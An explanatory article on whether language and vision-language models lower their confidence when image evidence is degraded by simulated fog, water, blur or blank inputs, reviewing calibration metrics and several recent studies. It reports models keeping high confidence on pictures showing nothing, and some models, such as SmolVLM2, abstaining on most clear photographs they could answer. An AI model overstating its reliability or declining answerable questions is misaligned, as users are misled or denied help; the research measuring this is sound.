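# Does a Model's Confidence Fall When Its Evidence Is Taken Away?

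## What it means for confidence to follow the evidence

A language model generates text, and a vision-language model does the same with an image as part of its input. Both can give an answer a confidence between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Developers use this number to decide when a system should answer, when it should decline to answer (abstention), and when it should hand the case to a person or another system (deferral). This only works if the number drops when the model loses information it needs.

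*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026), a preprint, tests five small open models on photographs in which a red box marks one object. The models are asked "What is the object inside the red box?" and given four options. Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, was correct 99% of the time on the clear photographs, 25% in the densest simulated fog, and 26% on a plain grey image containing only the box. Picking at random gives 25%. If the model's confidence followed the evidence, it would be near 0.99 on the clear photographs, fall as the fog thickened, and end near 0.25. On the grey image, the confidence computed from the model's output probabilities averaged 0.82.

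### Confidence signals

The easiest way to obtain a model's confidence is to ask in the prompt how sure it is, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100. The number it writes is called its *verbalised confidence*.

*Token-probability confidence* requires access to the model's output probabilities. Before producing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter can look up the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to 1, and take the largest. Fauzan and Surya do this and call the result internal confidence. With four options, it is always at least 0.25. Free-text answers run over several tokens, so the experimenter has to combine several probabilities, for example by taking their geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

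*Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer. For a one-letter answer it adds little, since over many samples the share settles near the probability that the model gives to that letter. It is more useful for free text, where one answer can be worded in many ways. However, *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model without the relevant knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time, which makes agreement perfect.

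### Calibration, ranking and what they miss

A confidence is *calibrated* if it agrees with accuracy: answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

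where $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Zero is a perfect score.

*Error-detection AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level.

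A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not depend on the evidence at all. Suppose half the images in a test are clear and half are blank, and a model's accuracy is 0.99 on the clear images and 0.25 on the blank ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.62. If the model reports a confidence of 0.62 on every image, all its answers fall into one bin, the mean confidence in that bin equals the accuracy, and the ECE is exactly zero. But the confidence is 0.37 too low on every clear image and 0.37 too high on every blank one, and because it never varies, it cannot be used to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct.

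| | Confidence on clear images | Confidence on blank images | ECE over the whole test | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant confidence | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Confidence that follows the evidence | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The Brier score in the last column is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Unlike ECE, it distinguishes the two cases.

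In the preprint *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation. They drew 100,000 questions of random difficulty and scored a forecaster that always reports 0.5, the average chance of success. It had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. They attribute this to ECE not being a proper scoring rule, which means a trivial forecast can minimise it just as well as the true probabilities can.

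AUROC has a different weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A model could have a confidence of 0.95 for every correct answer and 0.90 for every wrong one, however degraded its evidence. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but when its accuracy had dropped to 0.25, its mean confidence would still be about 0.91. A fixed cut-off of 0.8, meant to catch unreliable answers, would catch none of them. To find out whether confidence follows the evidence, an experimenter therefore has to compare mean confidence with accuracy at each level of degradation instead of pooling the levels.

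### What an ideal reasoner would do

Decision theory gives a standard for how far confidence should fall when evidence is taken away. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with coherent preferences never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good's theorem covers any choice with any payoffs. Applied to question answering, the choice is which answer to give, and the payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected payoff of the best choice is then the probability of the most probable answer, which is the confidence of an ideal reasoner.

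The proof for this case is short. Let $E$ be what the reasoner already has (the question and its options), let $F$ be the further evidence (the image), and let $k$ range over the possible answers. Whatever the image turns out to show, call it $f$, the best answer after seeing it is at least as probable as any particular answer $k$:

$$\max_j P(j\mid E,f)\;\ge\;P(k\mid E,f).$$

Multiply both sides by $P(f\mid E)$, the probability that the image shows $f$, and add up over everything it might show. The right-hand side becomes $P(k\mid E)$, by the law of total probability. Since the inequality holds for every $k$, it holds for the answer that looked best beforehand:

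$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k P(k\mid E,F)\,\big|\,E\bigr]\;\ge\;\max_k P(k\mid E).$$

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two are equal only if some answer is a best one whatever the image shows, in which case seeing the image could not have improved the choice.

Read from left to right, the inequality means that expected confidence falls or stays the same when someone takes the image away. An ideal reasoner's confidence equals its chance of being right, so its average confidence should fall by exactly as much as its accuracy does. In the red box example, that is a fall from 0.99 to about 0.25.

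Fog and blur replace the image with a worse one rather than deleting it. The result still holds because of a companion theorem, the data-processing inequality, by which processing an output further cannot, on average, increase the information it carries about the input. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) states the theorem for the leakage of secrets from computer programs. Simulated fog processes a clear photograph, so the foggy version can contain no information about the object that the clear one lacked.

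Evidence should raise confidence on average, but in a single case it may properly lower it. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a secret has three possible values, and an observer gives them probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. A program then produces an output that rules out the first value. The observer now knows more, but the two remaining values are equally likely, so the probability of the best guess has dropped from 7/8 to 1/2. With probability 7/8, the program would instead have confirmed the first value and left the observer certain. The expected confidence over both possible outputs is therefore 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2, or 15/16, which is higher than the initial 7/8.

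The same can happen with photographs. A blurred four-legged shape in a suburban garden is probably a dog, and a sharper picture may show that it isn't a dog without showing what it is. So one example of a model growing more confident as the picture gets worse doesn't show a fault in the model. The standard applies to averages over many questions.

Confidence also need not fall when prior knowledge already settles the answer. A model asked to name the colour of a stop sign in a photograph can say "red" without the photograph, and should stay confident. The same applies, though less obviously, when the wording of a question or the choice of wrong options gives the answer away. Fauzan and Surya guarded against this by selecting the wrong options so that each kind of object was about as likely to be a wrong option as the right one. Always choosing the most frequent kind of object would have scored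 0.29, barely above chance. Where an experimenter has not taken such care, accuracy on blank inputs measures how much prior knowledge helps, and the model's confidence on those inputs should match that accuracy.

This standard describes a reasoner with coherent probabilities that updates them correctly. Using it does not require assuming that language models are such reasoners. It defines how trustworthy confidence would behave, and the experiments measure how far a model's confidence departs from that behavior.

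### Lost evidence and unfamiliar inputs

*Evidence degradation* is any change to the input that removes information relevant to the answer. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used to fit a model or a threshold and the inputs it receives in use. The two often occur together, as when a model trained on clear photographs is given a foggy one, but either can occur alone. Earlier research on calibration has mostly concerned shift.

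Rewording a question shifts the input without removing any evidence. The new prompt may look unlike anything in the data used to set a threshold, but the image or passage that decides the answer is unchanged, so confidence should stay the same. Xia and colleagues include this as one of their tests, which they call robustness. Across nine language models, they found that confidence estimation methods with good calibration or good ranking could still fail this test or be insensitive to a change in the answer.

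A system for blind users would encounter loss of evidence without distribution shift every day. VizWiz, a collection of visual questions from blind photographers, contains many poor photographs and many questions that the photograph cannot answer. For a model tuned on such pictures, another blurred label is not unusual, but the label is still unreadable and the model's confidence ought to be low. The constant confidence of 0.62 is another example of loss without shift. If the developer set it on the same even mixture of clear and blank images that the model later receives, there is no shift, but the number is still wrong on every image.

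If a model's confidence falls when fog covers a photograph, the model may be responding to the missing information or only to how strange the picture looks. A useful control makes the picture look odd but leaves the answer visible. If confidence falls just as far under this control, it has not been tracking the evidence.

### How probable, and on how much evidence

Even an ideal confidence doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Hill (2019) describes two urns of black and white balls. An observer has seen two draws from one urn, one of them black, and a million draws from the other, half of them black. The observer may reasonably assign a probability of 1/2 to the next ball being black for both urns, but has far more evidence about the second. Philosophers following John Maynard Keynes call the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's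 *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that evidence can be evenly balanced because there is too little of it or because there is plenty and it conflicts.

A blank image leaves four answer options at a probability of 0.25 each because there is no evidence. A sharp picture of an object that fits all four descriptions equally well would also leave them at 0.25 each. The difference matters to someone deciding what to do next, since a better photograph would help only if the image is blank. A single probability cannot convey this difference, but an abstention option that gives a reason, such as "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", can.

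Token probabilities lose the amount of evidence by construction, if they ever had it. A model first computes a raw score, or *logit*, $z_k$ for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Ma and colleagues give the example of two tokens with logits of 20 and 18, and two others with logits of 30 and 28. Both pairs get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

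Their other illustration comes from Llama 2, a family of open language models from Meta. When the prompt asked for the name of an American president, the most probable first token of a name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. The probability was very high when the prompt asked about the future of the universe, for which the model had only one hypothesis. So a doubtful free-text answer can have a higher token probability than a correct one, if the doubtful answer is the only one the model has and the correct answer is one of several.

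Ma and colleagues propose using the size of the logits as a measure of evidence. They argue that training raises the logits of tokens that the model has often seen in similar contexts. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the proposal to models whose logits are hidden, using a substitute model that imitates them. However, the method assumes that logits measure evidence, and even if they do, softmax discards that information.

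When a model gives four mutually exclusive options equal logits, softmax assigns each a probability of 0.25. Softmax therefore doesn't explain a confidence of 0.82 on a grey rectangle, although its probabilities can't show why a model rates the options equally when it does.

### The effect of the prompt

A model's confidence in a single answer can take different values depending on how it is measured, as Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, a preprint on text-only models. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B) on four sets of short questions, for 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model gave an answer and a stated probability in a single reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the verdict on whether the answer was right fixed, and changed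 only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability. That text was the bare question in one condition and the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, in another.

Mean token-probability confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, although the answers and the evidence for them were identical. The mean was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. The same models therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on which prompt is used to measure their confidence.

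The average AUROC of token-probability confidence also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, which means that the ranking of the answers changed as well as the level of confidence. Rescaling could have corrected a change in level alone. Verbalised confidence, which stayed fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702, higher than that of token-probability confidence in one condition and lower in the other. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this reversal was too large to attribute to sampling noise. Kim and Kang found the same shift in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. The shift was weaker and had no consistent direction in versions of the five models without instruction tuning.

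When the experimenters built up the prompt piece by piece, an instruction to reply with only a short guess raised the AUROC by 0.109. The request for a probability barely affected the ranking, changing the AUROC by −0.002, though it did move the level. Two experiments whose prompts don't mention confidence can therefore still get different results if only one includes an instruction to answer briefly. The effect of that instruction was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options, as in the question about the red box. Four of the five models then shifted little, but Qwen3.5-9B still shifted a good deal.

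Stated confidence also differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang put an answer into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. On average, the model gave the reference answer a probability just 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model, and in 46% of pairs it gave both the same number. When the supplied answer belonged to a different question, the average probability was 0.183, so stated confidence can drop when the mismatch is large enough.

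These experiments cover short English questions and open models that answer without reasoning first. They remove no evidence, so they don't show how confidence changes when an image goes dark. They do show that changing the prompt can move average confidence by nearly 0.6 with the same evidence, most of the difference between 0.99 and 0.25. A comparison between clear and degraded inputs therefore needs the same prompt, answer format and way of computing confidence for both. If an experimenter offers the option "I cannot tell" only with the degraded images, a change in confidence could come from the added option or from the degradation.

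## Objects seen through fog and murky water

Fauzan and Surya met these conditions in the red box experiment. They used the same question, options and confidence calculation in clear air and in dense fog. They offered the chance to decline in a separate prompt, which they used on both clear and foggy images.

The researchers took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined and named the objects. Every photograph contained a vehicle or some other outdoor object, so that fog was plausible. They picked one object to ask about in each photograph, favouring the rarer kinds so that people would not dominate, and drew the red box after adding the fog so that the box did not fade. Besides Qwen3-VL-2B, they tested the larger Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-2B from Shanghai AI Laboratory, SmolVLM2-2.2B from Hugging Face and Gemma-4-E2B from Google.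 The models have between 2 and 5 billion parameters. To save time, they tested Gemma-4-E2B on only the first 600 photographs and Qwen3-VL-4B on only the first 400.

### How the fog works

Fog removes part of the light travelling from an object to the camera and adds a pale light of its own. The Koschmieder model, a standard description from atmospheric optics, gives the brightness of a pixel as

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta z}.$$

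Here $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), $z$ is the distance to the object in metres, and $\beta$ is how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The visibility $V$ is the distance at which the contrast of a black object drops to 2%. Since $e^{-3.912}$ is 0.02, $\beta = 3.912/V$.

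Fauzan and Surya tested eight levels of visibility, halving it at each step from 250 m to 1.95 m. In half of their scenes, the median distance was more than 13.8 m. From an object 13.8 m away, 81% of the light gets through when the visibility is 250 m, 42% at 62.5 m, 3% at 15.6 m and 0.1% at 7.8 m.

Anyone who knew $t$ and $A$ could reverse the equation, so information is lost only when the result is stored in 256 levels of brightness. At a visibility of 15.6 m, the whole range from black to white at that distance shrinks to about four of those levels, and at 7.8 m to less than one. Nearer objects remain distinguishable at lower visibility.

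A photograph does not record distances, so the experimenters estimated them from the clear image with Depth Anything V2, a model that predicts how far away each pixel is. They have not verified the scale of these estimates. But only the ratio $z/V$ enters the equation, so if every estimated distance were twice the true one, every visibility in the results would need to be halved, and the ratios between visibilities would not change. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) had already built fog from the same equation and showed that estimated distances could extend it to COCO. It criticized the usual fog effects for treating near and far objects alike.

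In the underwater images, each colour has its own $\beta$. Pure water absorbs red light about 28 times as strongly as blue, so the picture turns blue as the visibility drops. The stated visibility is that of the least absorbed colour, so a visibility of ten metres under water is not the same condition as ten metres in fog. The simulated water contains no particles and doesn't blur anything, so it resembles clear ocean seen across a long distance more than a muddy river.

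### Down the sweep

The experimenters started each of the model's replies with "Answer:", so that the first token it generated was its choice. They took the most probable option as its answer and that option's rescaled probability as its token-probability confidence. The prompt also asked for a verbalised confidence after the answer. A separate prompt added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and another used "I don't know" as the fifth option instead. The experimenters counted the model as abstaining if the fifth option was the most probable.

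For Qwen3-VL-2B in fog, the results were as follows.

| Visibility | Accuracy | Token-probability confidence | Verbalised confidence | Abstains: "too unclear" | Abstains: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 250 m | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 125 m | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 62.5 m | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
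| 31.3 m | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 15.6 m | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 7.8 m | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 3.9 m | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 1.95 m | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Down to a visibility of 62.5 m, the picture looks quite different, but the model still identifies the object and its confidence is about right. Performance worsens most between 31 m and 4 m. Over the whole range tested, accuracy fell by 0.74, while token-probability confidence fell by 0.19 and verbalised confidence by 0.05.

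The blank and shuffled images show that 0.25 is the right floor for accuracy. On a plain grey image with only the box, the five models scored between 0.24 and 0.30. When the experimenters paired each question with a clear photograph of a different scene, the models scored between 0.25 and 0.29. A clear photograph of the wrong scene therefore doesn't help, and the models can infer little from the options alone. The options did affect accuracy in a 200-image pilot, where the models scored only 0.11 to 0.16 on blank images because of how the wrong options had been chosen. Leaving this flaw in place would have made the models look more overconfident than they are.

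### The blind-spot width

To put a number on the lag, Fauzan and Surya compare two visibilities. $V_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its value on clear images to chance. $V_{\mathrm{aware}}$ is the visibility at which some warning signal has gone half of its own way: down towards chance for a confidence, up towards 1 for the abstain rate. The blind-spot width is

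$$W=\log_{10}\frac{V_{\mathrm{acc}}}{V_{\mathrm{aware}}}.$$

The measure is zero if accuracy and the signal reach their halfway points at the same fog thickness, positive if the signal gets there in thicker fog than accuracy does, and negative if it gets there in thinner fog.

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the halfway point for accuracy is 0.62. Accuracy was 0.74 at 15.6 m and 0.38 at 7.8 m, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the crossing at 12.4 m. The halfway point for token-probability confidence is about 0.63, and the confidence never fell below 0.80. There is no crossing to report, so the experimenters use the last visibility they tried:

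$$W\;\ge\;\log_{10}\frac{12.4}{1.95}\;\approx\;0.80.$$

This is a lower bound because any crossing must occur at a visibility below 1.95 m, which would make $V_{\mathrm{aware}}$ smaller and $W$ larger. Confidence therefore lags accuracy by a factor of at least six in visibility. There may well be no crossing at all, because the model's confidence was no lower on a plain grey image, which is in effect infinitely thick fog.

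The bound therefore depends partly on where the sweep stopped. Halving the visibility once more would have raised it by 0.30 without any change in the model. Comparing bounds is also misleading. Qwen3-VL-2B has a bound of 1.05 under water, but only because its accuracy fails sooner there, at 22.1 m on the underwater scale. Its confidence at the end of the sweep is nearly the same in both conditions, 0.82 under water and 0.81 in fog.

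### Ranking the answers

Among answers at the same fog level, token-probability confidence remained useful at first as the fog thickened. For Qwen3-VL-2B, its error-detection AUROC was 0.98 at 62.5 m and 0.89 at 15.6 m, where a quarter of the answers were already wrong, but 0.53 at 1.95 m. This low value isn't a fault in itself, because when the picture shows nothing, the right answers are lucky guesses that even an ideal reasoner could not tell from wrong ones. However, an ideal reasoner would give every such answer a confidence of about 0.25.

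A fixed confidence threshold would have accepted many of these guesses. Fauzan and Surya pooled the four murkiest levels in fog and water and examined the answers with a token-probability confidence of at least 0.9. Of Qwen3-VL-2B's 8,000 answers, 4,112 met this threshold, and 45% of those were correct. InternVL3.5-2B gave 1,713 such answers, of which 50% were correct, and Gemma-4-E2B gave 2,167, of which 46% were correct. These percentages depend on the mix of levels, since most answers are still right at 15.6 m in fog. They would be lower on wholly unreadable pictures.

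### The other models

Clear images and fog at 1.95 m compare as follows for the five models.

| Model | Accuracy | Token-probability confidence | Verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 → 0.25 | 1.00 → 0.81 | 0.95 → 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 → 0.24 | 0.98 → 0.68 | 0.90 → 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96 → 0.29 | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 → 0.31 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 0.95 → 0.61 |
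| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.38 | no usable number |

InternVL3.5-2B stated slightly higher confidence when the object was hidden than when it was in plain view. Ferdous (2026) found in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* that severe low light also greatly reduced accuracy but barely changed either kind of confidence.

SmolVLM2 is the only model whose token-probability confidence fell along with its accuracy, with a blind-spot width of 0.07. Its confidence is below its accuracy from clear images down to 15.6 m, then above it in thicker fog, ending at 0.38 against an accuracy of 0.25. Fauzan and Surya's description of it as under-confident throughout therefore doesn't quite match their numbers. Its error is much smaller than that of the other four models. The small width does not show the under-confidence, because $W$ depends on when the two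 curves fall, not how far apart they are.

Qwen3-VL-4B is the exception for verbalised confidence. Its stated confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 at 15.6 m, 0.72 at 7.8 m and 0.61 at the end, while its token-probability confidence stayed at 0.84 or above. The drop is a real response to the fog, though 0.61 is still twice the model's accuracy. This result comes from one model on 400 photographs, and the experimenters do not attribute the drop to the model's size.

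### Giving the model a way to decline

When the models have an option to abstain because of the image, abstention rises closely in step with the fall in accuracy in four of the five. At 7.8 m in fog, Qwen3-VL-2B chose this option on 85% of the questions, Gemma-4-E2B on 92%, Qwen3-VL-4B on 95% and InternVL3.5-2B on 97%. Their blind-spot widths in fog lie between −0.21 and −0.06, so abstention reached its halfway point slightly before accuracy did. The confidence of these same four models hardly changed in the fog.

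A model that abstains early can decline questions it would have answered correctly. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-4B was right on 74% of the photographs when it had to choose an object, but it declined to answer on 64% when it was allowed to. Even if it declined all 26% that it got wrong when forced to choose, it also declined at least 38% that it could have named correctly.

Replacing the option with "I don't know" made little difference to Gemma-4-E2B, some difference to InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and a large difference to Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen3-VL-2B's abstain rate at 7.8 m fell from 85% to 53%, and its width in fog rose to 0.18, with the halfway point at about 8 m instead of 14 m. Under water it chose "I don't know" on at most 30% of the questions, even when its accuracy was at chance. The two options call for the same decision, since a model that can't tell what is in the box because the image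 is unclear also doesn't know what is in it. A model that was assessing its own chance of being right would have abstained at much more similar rates with the two options.

An abstain rate also doesn't show whether a model abstains on the right pictures. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tests this with questions about where objects are in a scene. When an obstruction made some questions unanswerable, no model scored above 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained).

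### Do the models know they cannot see?

The rest of the fog results make it doubtful that the models can detect when they can't see and need only the right option to express it. *TRAPSBench* (2026) makes a similar claim about questions on videos, that models encode a restraint they fail to express.

Fauzan and Surya also asked the models yes/no questions about the same boxes, such as whether the object inside was a dog. They asked each question twice, once with the correct name and once with a wrong one, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5. As the fog thickened, the confident models began to answer "No" to nearly every question. At 1.95 m, Qwen3-VL-2B got none of the correct-name questions right and all of the wrong-name questions right, with an average token-probability confidence of 1.00.

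The models rarely abstained on the yes/no questions. At 7.8 m in fog, the four models that had chosen "too unclear" on 85% to 97% of the identification questions chose it on between 1% and 10% of the yes/no questions, although the photographs, the fog and the wording of the option were the same. Qwen3-VL-4B's abstention rate rose to 15% at 15.6 m, then fell back to zero as the object vanished.

Half of these "No" answers are wrong at a confidence of nearly 1, so anyone relying on the confidence would be badly misled. One could still defend the answer, since a box that looks empty in a sense doesn't contain a dog. The experimenters conclude that the question measures whether a model judges the object to be visible.

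A simpler explanation than self-knowledge is that the models pick whichever option best describes the picture. When the picture is a white rectangle and the other options name four objects, "the image is too unclear" is the best description. If "No" is an option, it fits an empty box well enough. This would also explain why "I don't know", which describes the answerer rather than the picture, worked less well for Qwen3-VL-2B. It doesn't explain why "I don't know" worked well for Gemma-4-E2B on the identification task, so it can't be the full explanation.

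*Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "Unknown" option to yes/no questions about objects in images. Several models chose it more often as the images got worse, though the size of the increase varied greatly between models.

A high abstain rate in fog can't show that a model is responding to the fog unless the model rarely abstains on clear images. At 7.8 m in fog, SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" on every identification question, more than any of the other four models. But it also chose that option on 96% of the clear photographs, although it could name 85% of the objects when it had to answer. When the option was "I don't know" instead, it abstained on 48% of the clear photographs.

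### Asking for confidence in other words

The verbalised confidence might have stayed flat because of how the request was worded. To check this, Fauzan and Surya tried three wordings on the first 300 photographs with Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B. One was the original request, one asked for the likelihood that the answer was correct, and one added "if the image is too unclear to be sure, give a low number".

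At 1.95 m in fog, Qwen3-VL-2B was right on 22% of these photographs. Its average stated confidence was 0.90 with the original wording, 0.73 when it was asked for the likelihood of being correct, and 0.96 when it was told to give a low number for unclear images. InternVL3.5-2B was right on 26%, and its averages for the same three wordings were 0.94, 0.99 and 0.90. Changing the wording changed the average confidence, as Kim and Kang found with text-only models, but confidence did not follow accuracy with any of the wordings.

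The instruction's failure is the most informative of these results, because the instruction mentions the unclear image just as the successful abstain option does. The models could match that description to the picture when it was an answer choice, but they could not, or did not, use it to lower their stated confidence.

Even for the yes/no questions, no single confidence signal is reliable. On those questions, InternVL3.5-2B's verbalised confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.40 as its accuracy fell, but its token-probability confidence stayed at 0.92. On the identification task, the same model's verbalised confidence did not fall.

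It is unclear how far these results apply to real fog or to larger models. The fog was an even layer added to photographs taken in clear air, without the blur that real fog causes. The models were given images of at most 448 by 448 pixels or the equivalent and answered without reasoning first. All the results come from one sample of photographs, and no people were tested for comparison, so the visibility at which a person would fail is unknown. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its data are available only on request. These weaknesses matter more for the visibilities in metres than for the finding that confidence stayed high on pictures containing nothing, because confidence also stayed high on blank images, which involved no fog or estimated distances.

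### Why standard fog tests miss the problem

Most tests of damaged images grade fog from 1 to 5 rather than measuring it in metres. This convention comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with 15 kinds of damage applied at five severities each. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture, and it doesn't depend on how far away anything is.

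Fauzan and Surya applied this fog to their own photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 0.98 at severity 1 and 0.97 at severity 5, and all five models stayed within 5 percentage points of their accuracy on clear images. Averaged over models and both kinds of question, accuracy varied by 2.2 points across the five severities, compared with 55.4 points across the sweep in metres.

They then matched each severity to the simulated fog that leaves the same contrast. Severities 1 to 5 correspond to typical visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, but accuracy reaches its halfway point at 12 to 16 m, depending on the model. Severities 3 and 4 have almost the same visibility because the software uses the same fog strength for both and changes only the texture.

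The conversion into metres is rough. The measure of contrast that the experimenters chose in advance put severity 5 at 152 m and severity 1 at 128 m, as if the fog cleared with rising severity, because the cloud pattern itself adds contrast. They replaced the measure after seeing this, but even with the new one, the equivalent visibility for a given severity varies six- to eightfold between photographs. Equal contrast also doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. In *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that looks for people in aerial photographs, one detector found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust, although the contrast was nearly the same. The accuracies under ImageNet-C fog don't depend on the conversion, though, and they show that this fog never reaches the range where the models fail.

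Other research has found the same scale unreliable for other kinds of damage. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, show that two programs can both offer "Gaussian blur" from 1 to 5 but apply different amounts at each level. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that the strongest darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average across nine open vision-language models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, while the mildest "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object. Yet with fog at that level, Qwen3-VL-2B still names 97% of the objects.

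A test of confidence can therefore miss the fault completely. At 62.5 m, within the range that the standard severities cover, Qwen3-VL-2B had an accuracy of 0.97 and a token-probability confidence of 0.99. An experimenter who stopped there would report that the model is robust to fog and well calibrated in it. Small changes can still show up at such levels. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that mild damage could raise accuracy while making the option probabilities less reliable. But to find out whether confidence falls when the evidence is gone, an experimenter has to keep degrading the picture until accuracy is no better than on a blank one.

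## Dark, blurred and compressed photographs

Few photographs show dense fog, but many are dark, blurred or heavily compressed. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025), presented at the TrustNLP workshop on trustworthy language processing, was an early test of whether models' stated confidence falls with this kind of damage. It covered GPT-4 Vision (OpenAI), Gemini Pro Vision (Google) and Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic). Newer models have since replaced all three.

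### Three commercial models

The experimenters asked 36 ordinary questions, such as what colour a plane is, 29 deliberately tricky ones, and 13 that required counting. Each model saw every photograph undamaged and with three kinds of damage (random noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression), each at five severities. The experimenters checked all the replies, more than 3,700, by hand.

On the ordinary questions, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every severity of damage. Accuracy slipped as the damage increased, while confidence stayed fairly stable. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly on the tricky questions. A straight line fitted to ECE against severity explained 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE on the tricky questions, compared with 11% to 93% on the ordinary ones. These percentages measure how steadily ECE rose, not how much, and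 each line was fitted to only a few points.

Stated confidence fell with image quality in some examples but not in others. GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. When the picture contained some noise, it reported nothing unusual about the sheep, still with 95% confidence. As a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became more blurred, Claude 3 Opus changed its answer to Lake Como in Italy, and its stated confidence dropped from 90% to 60%.

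For the counting questions, the models had to give a 95% confidence interval for the true number. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the intervals contained it. Damaging the photographs made little difference, since the intervals were already far too narrow on the clean ones.

### What refusals do to the score

The models sometimes declined to answer when a picture was badly damaged. Borszukovszki and colleagues counted these replies as neither right nor wrong and recorded no confidence for them. GPT-4 Vision declined much more often than the other two models on the tricky questions, and it also had the lowest ECE.

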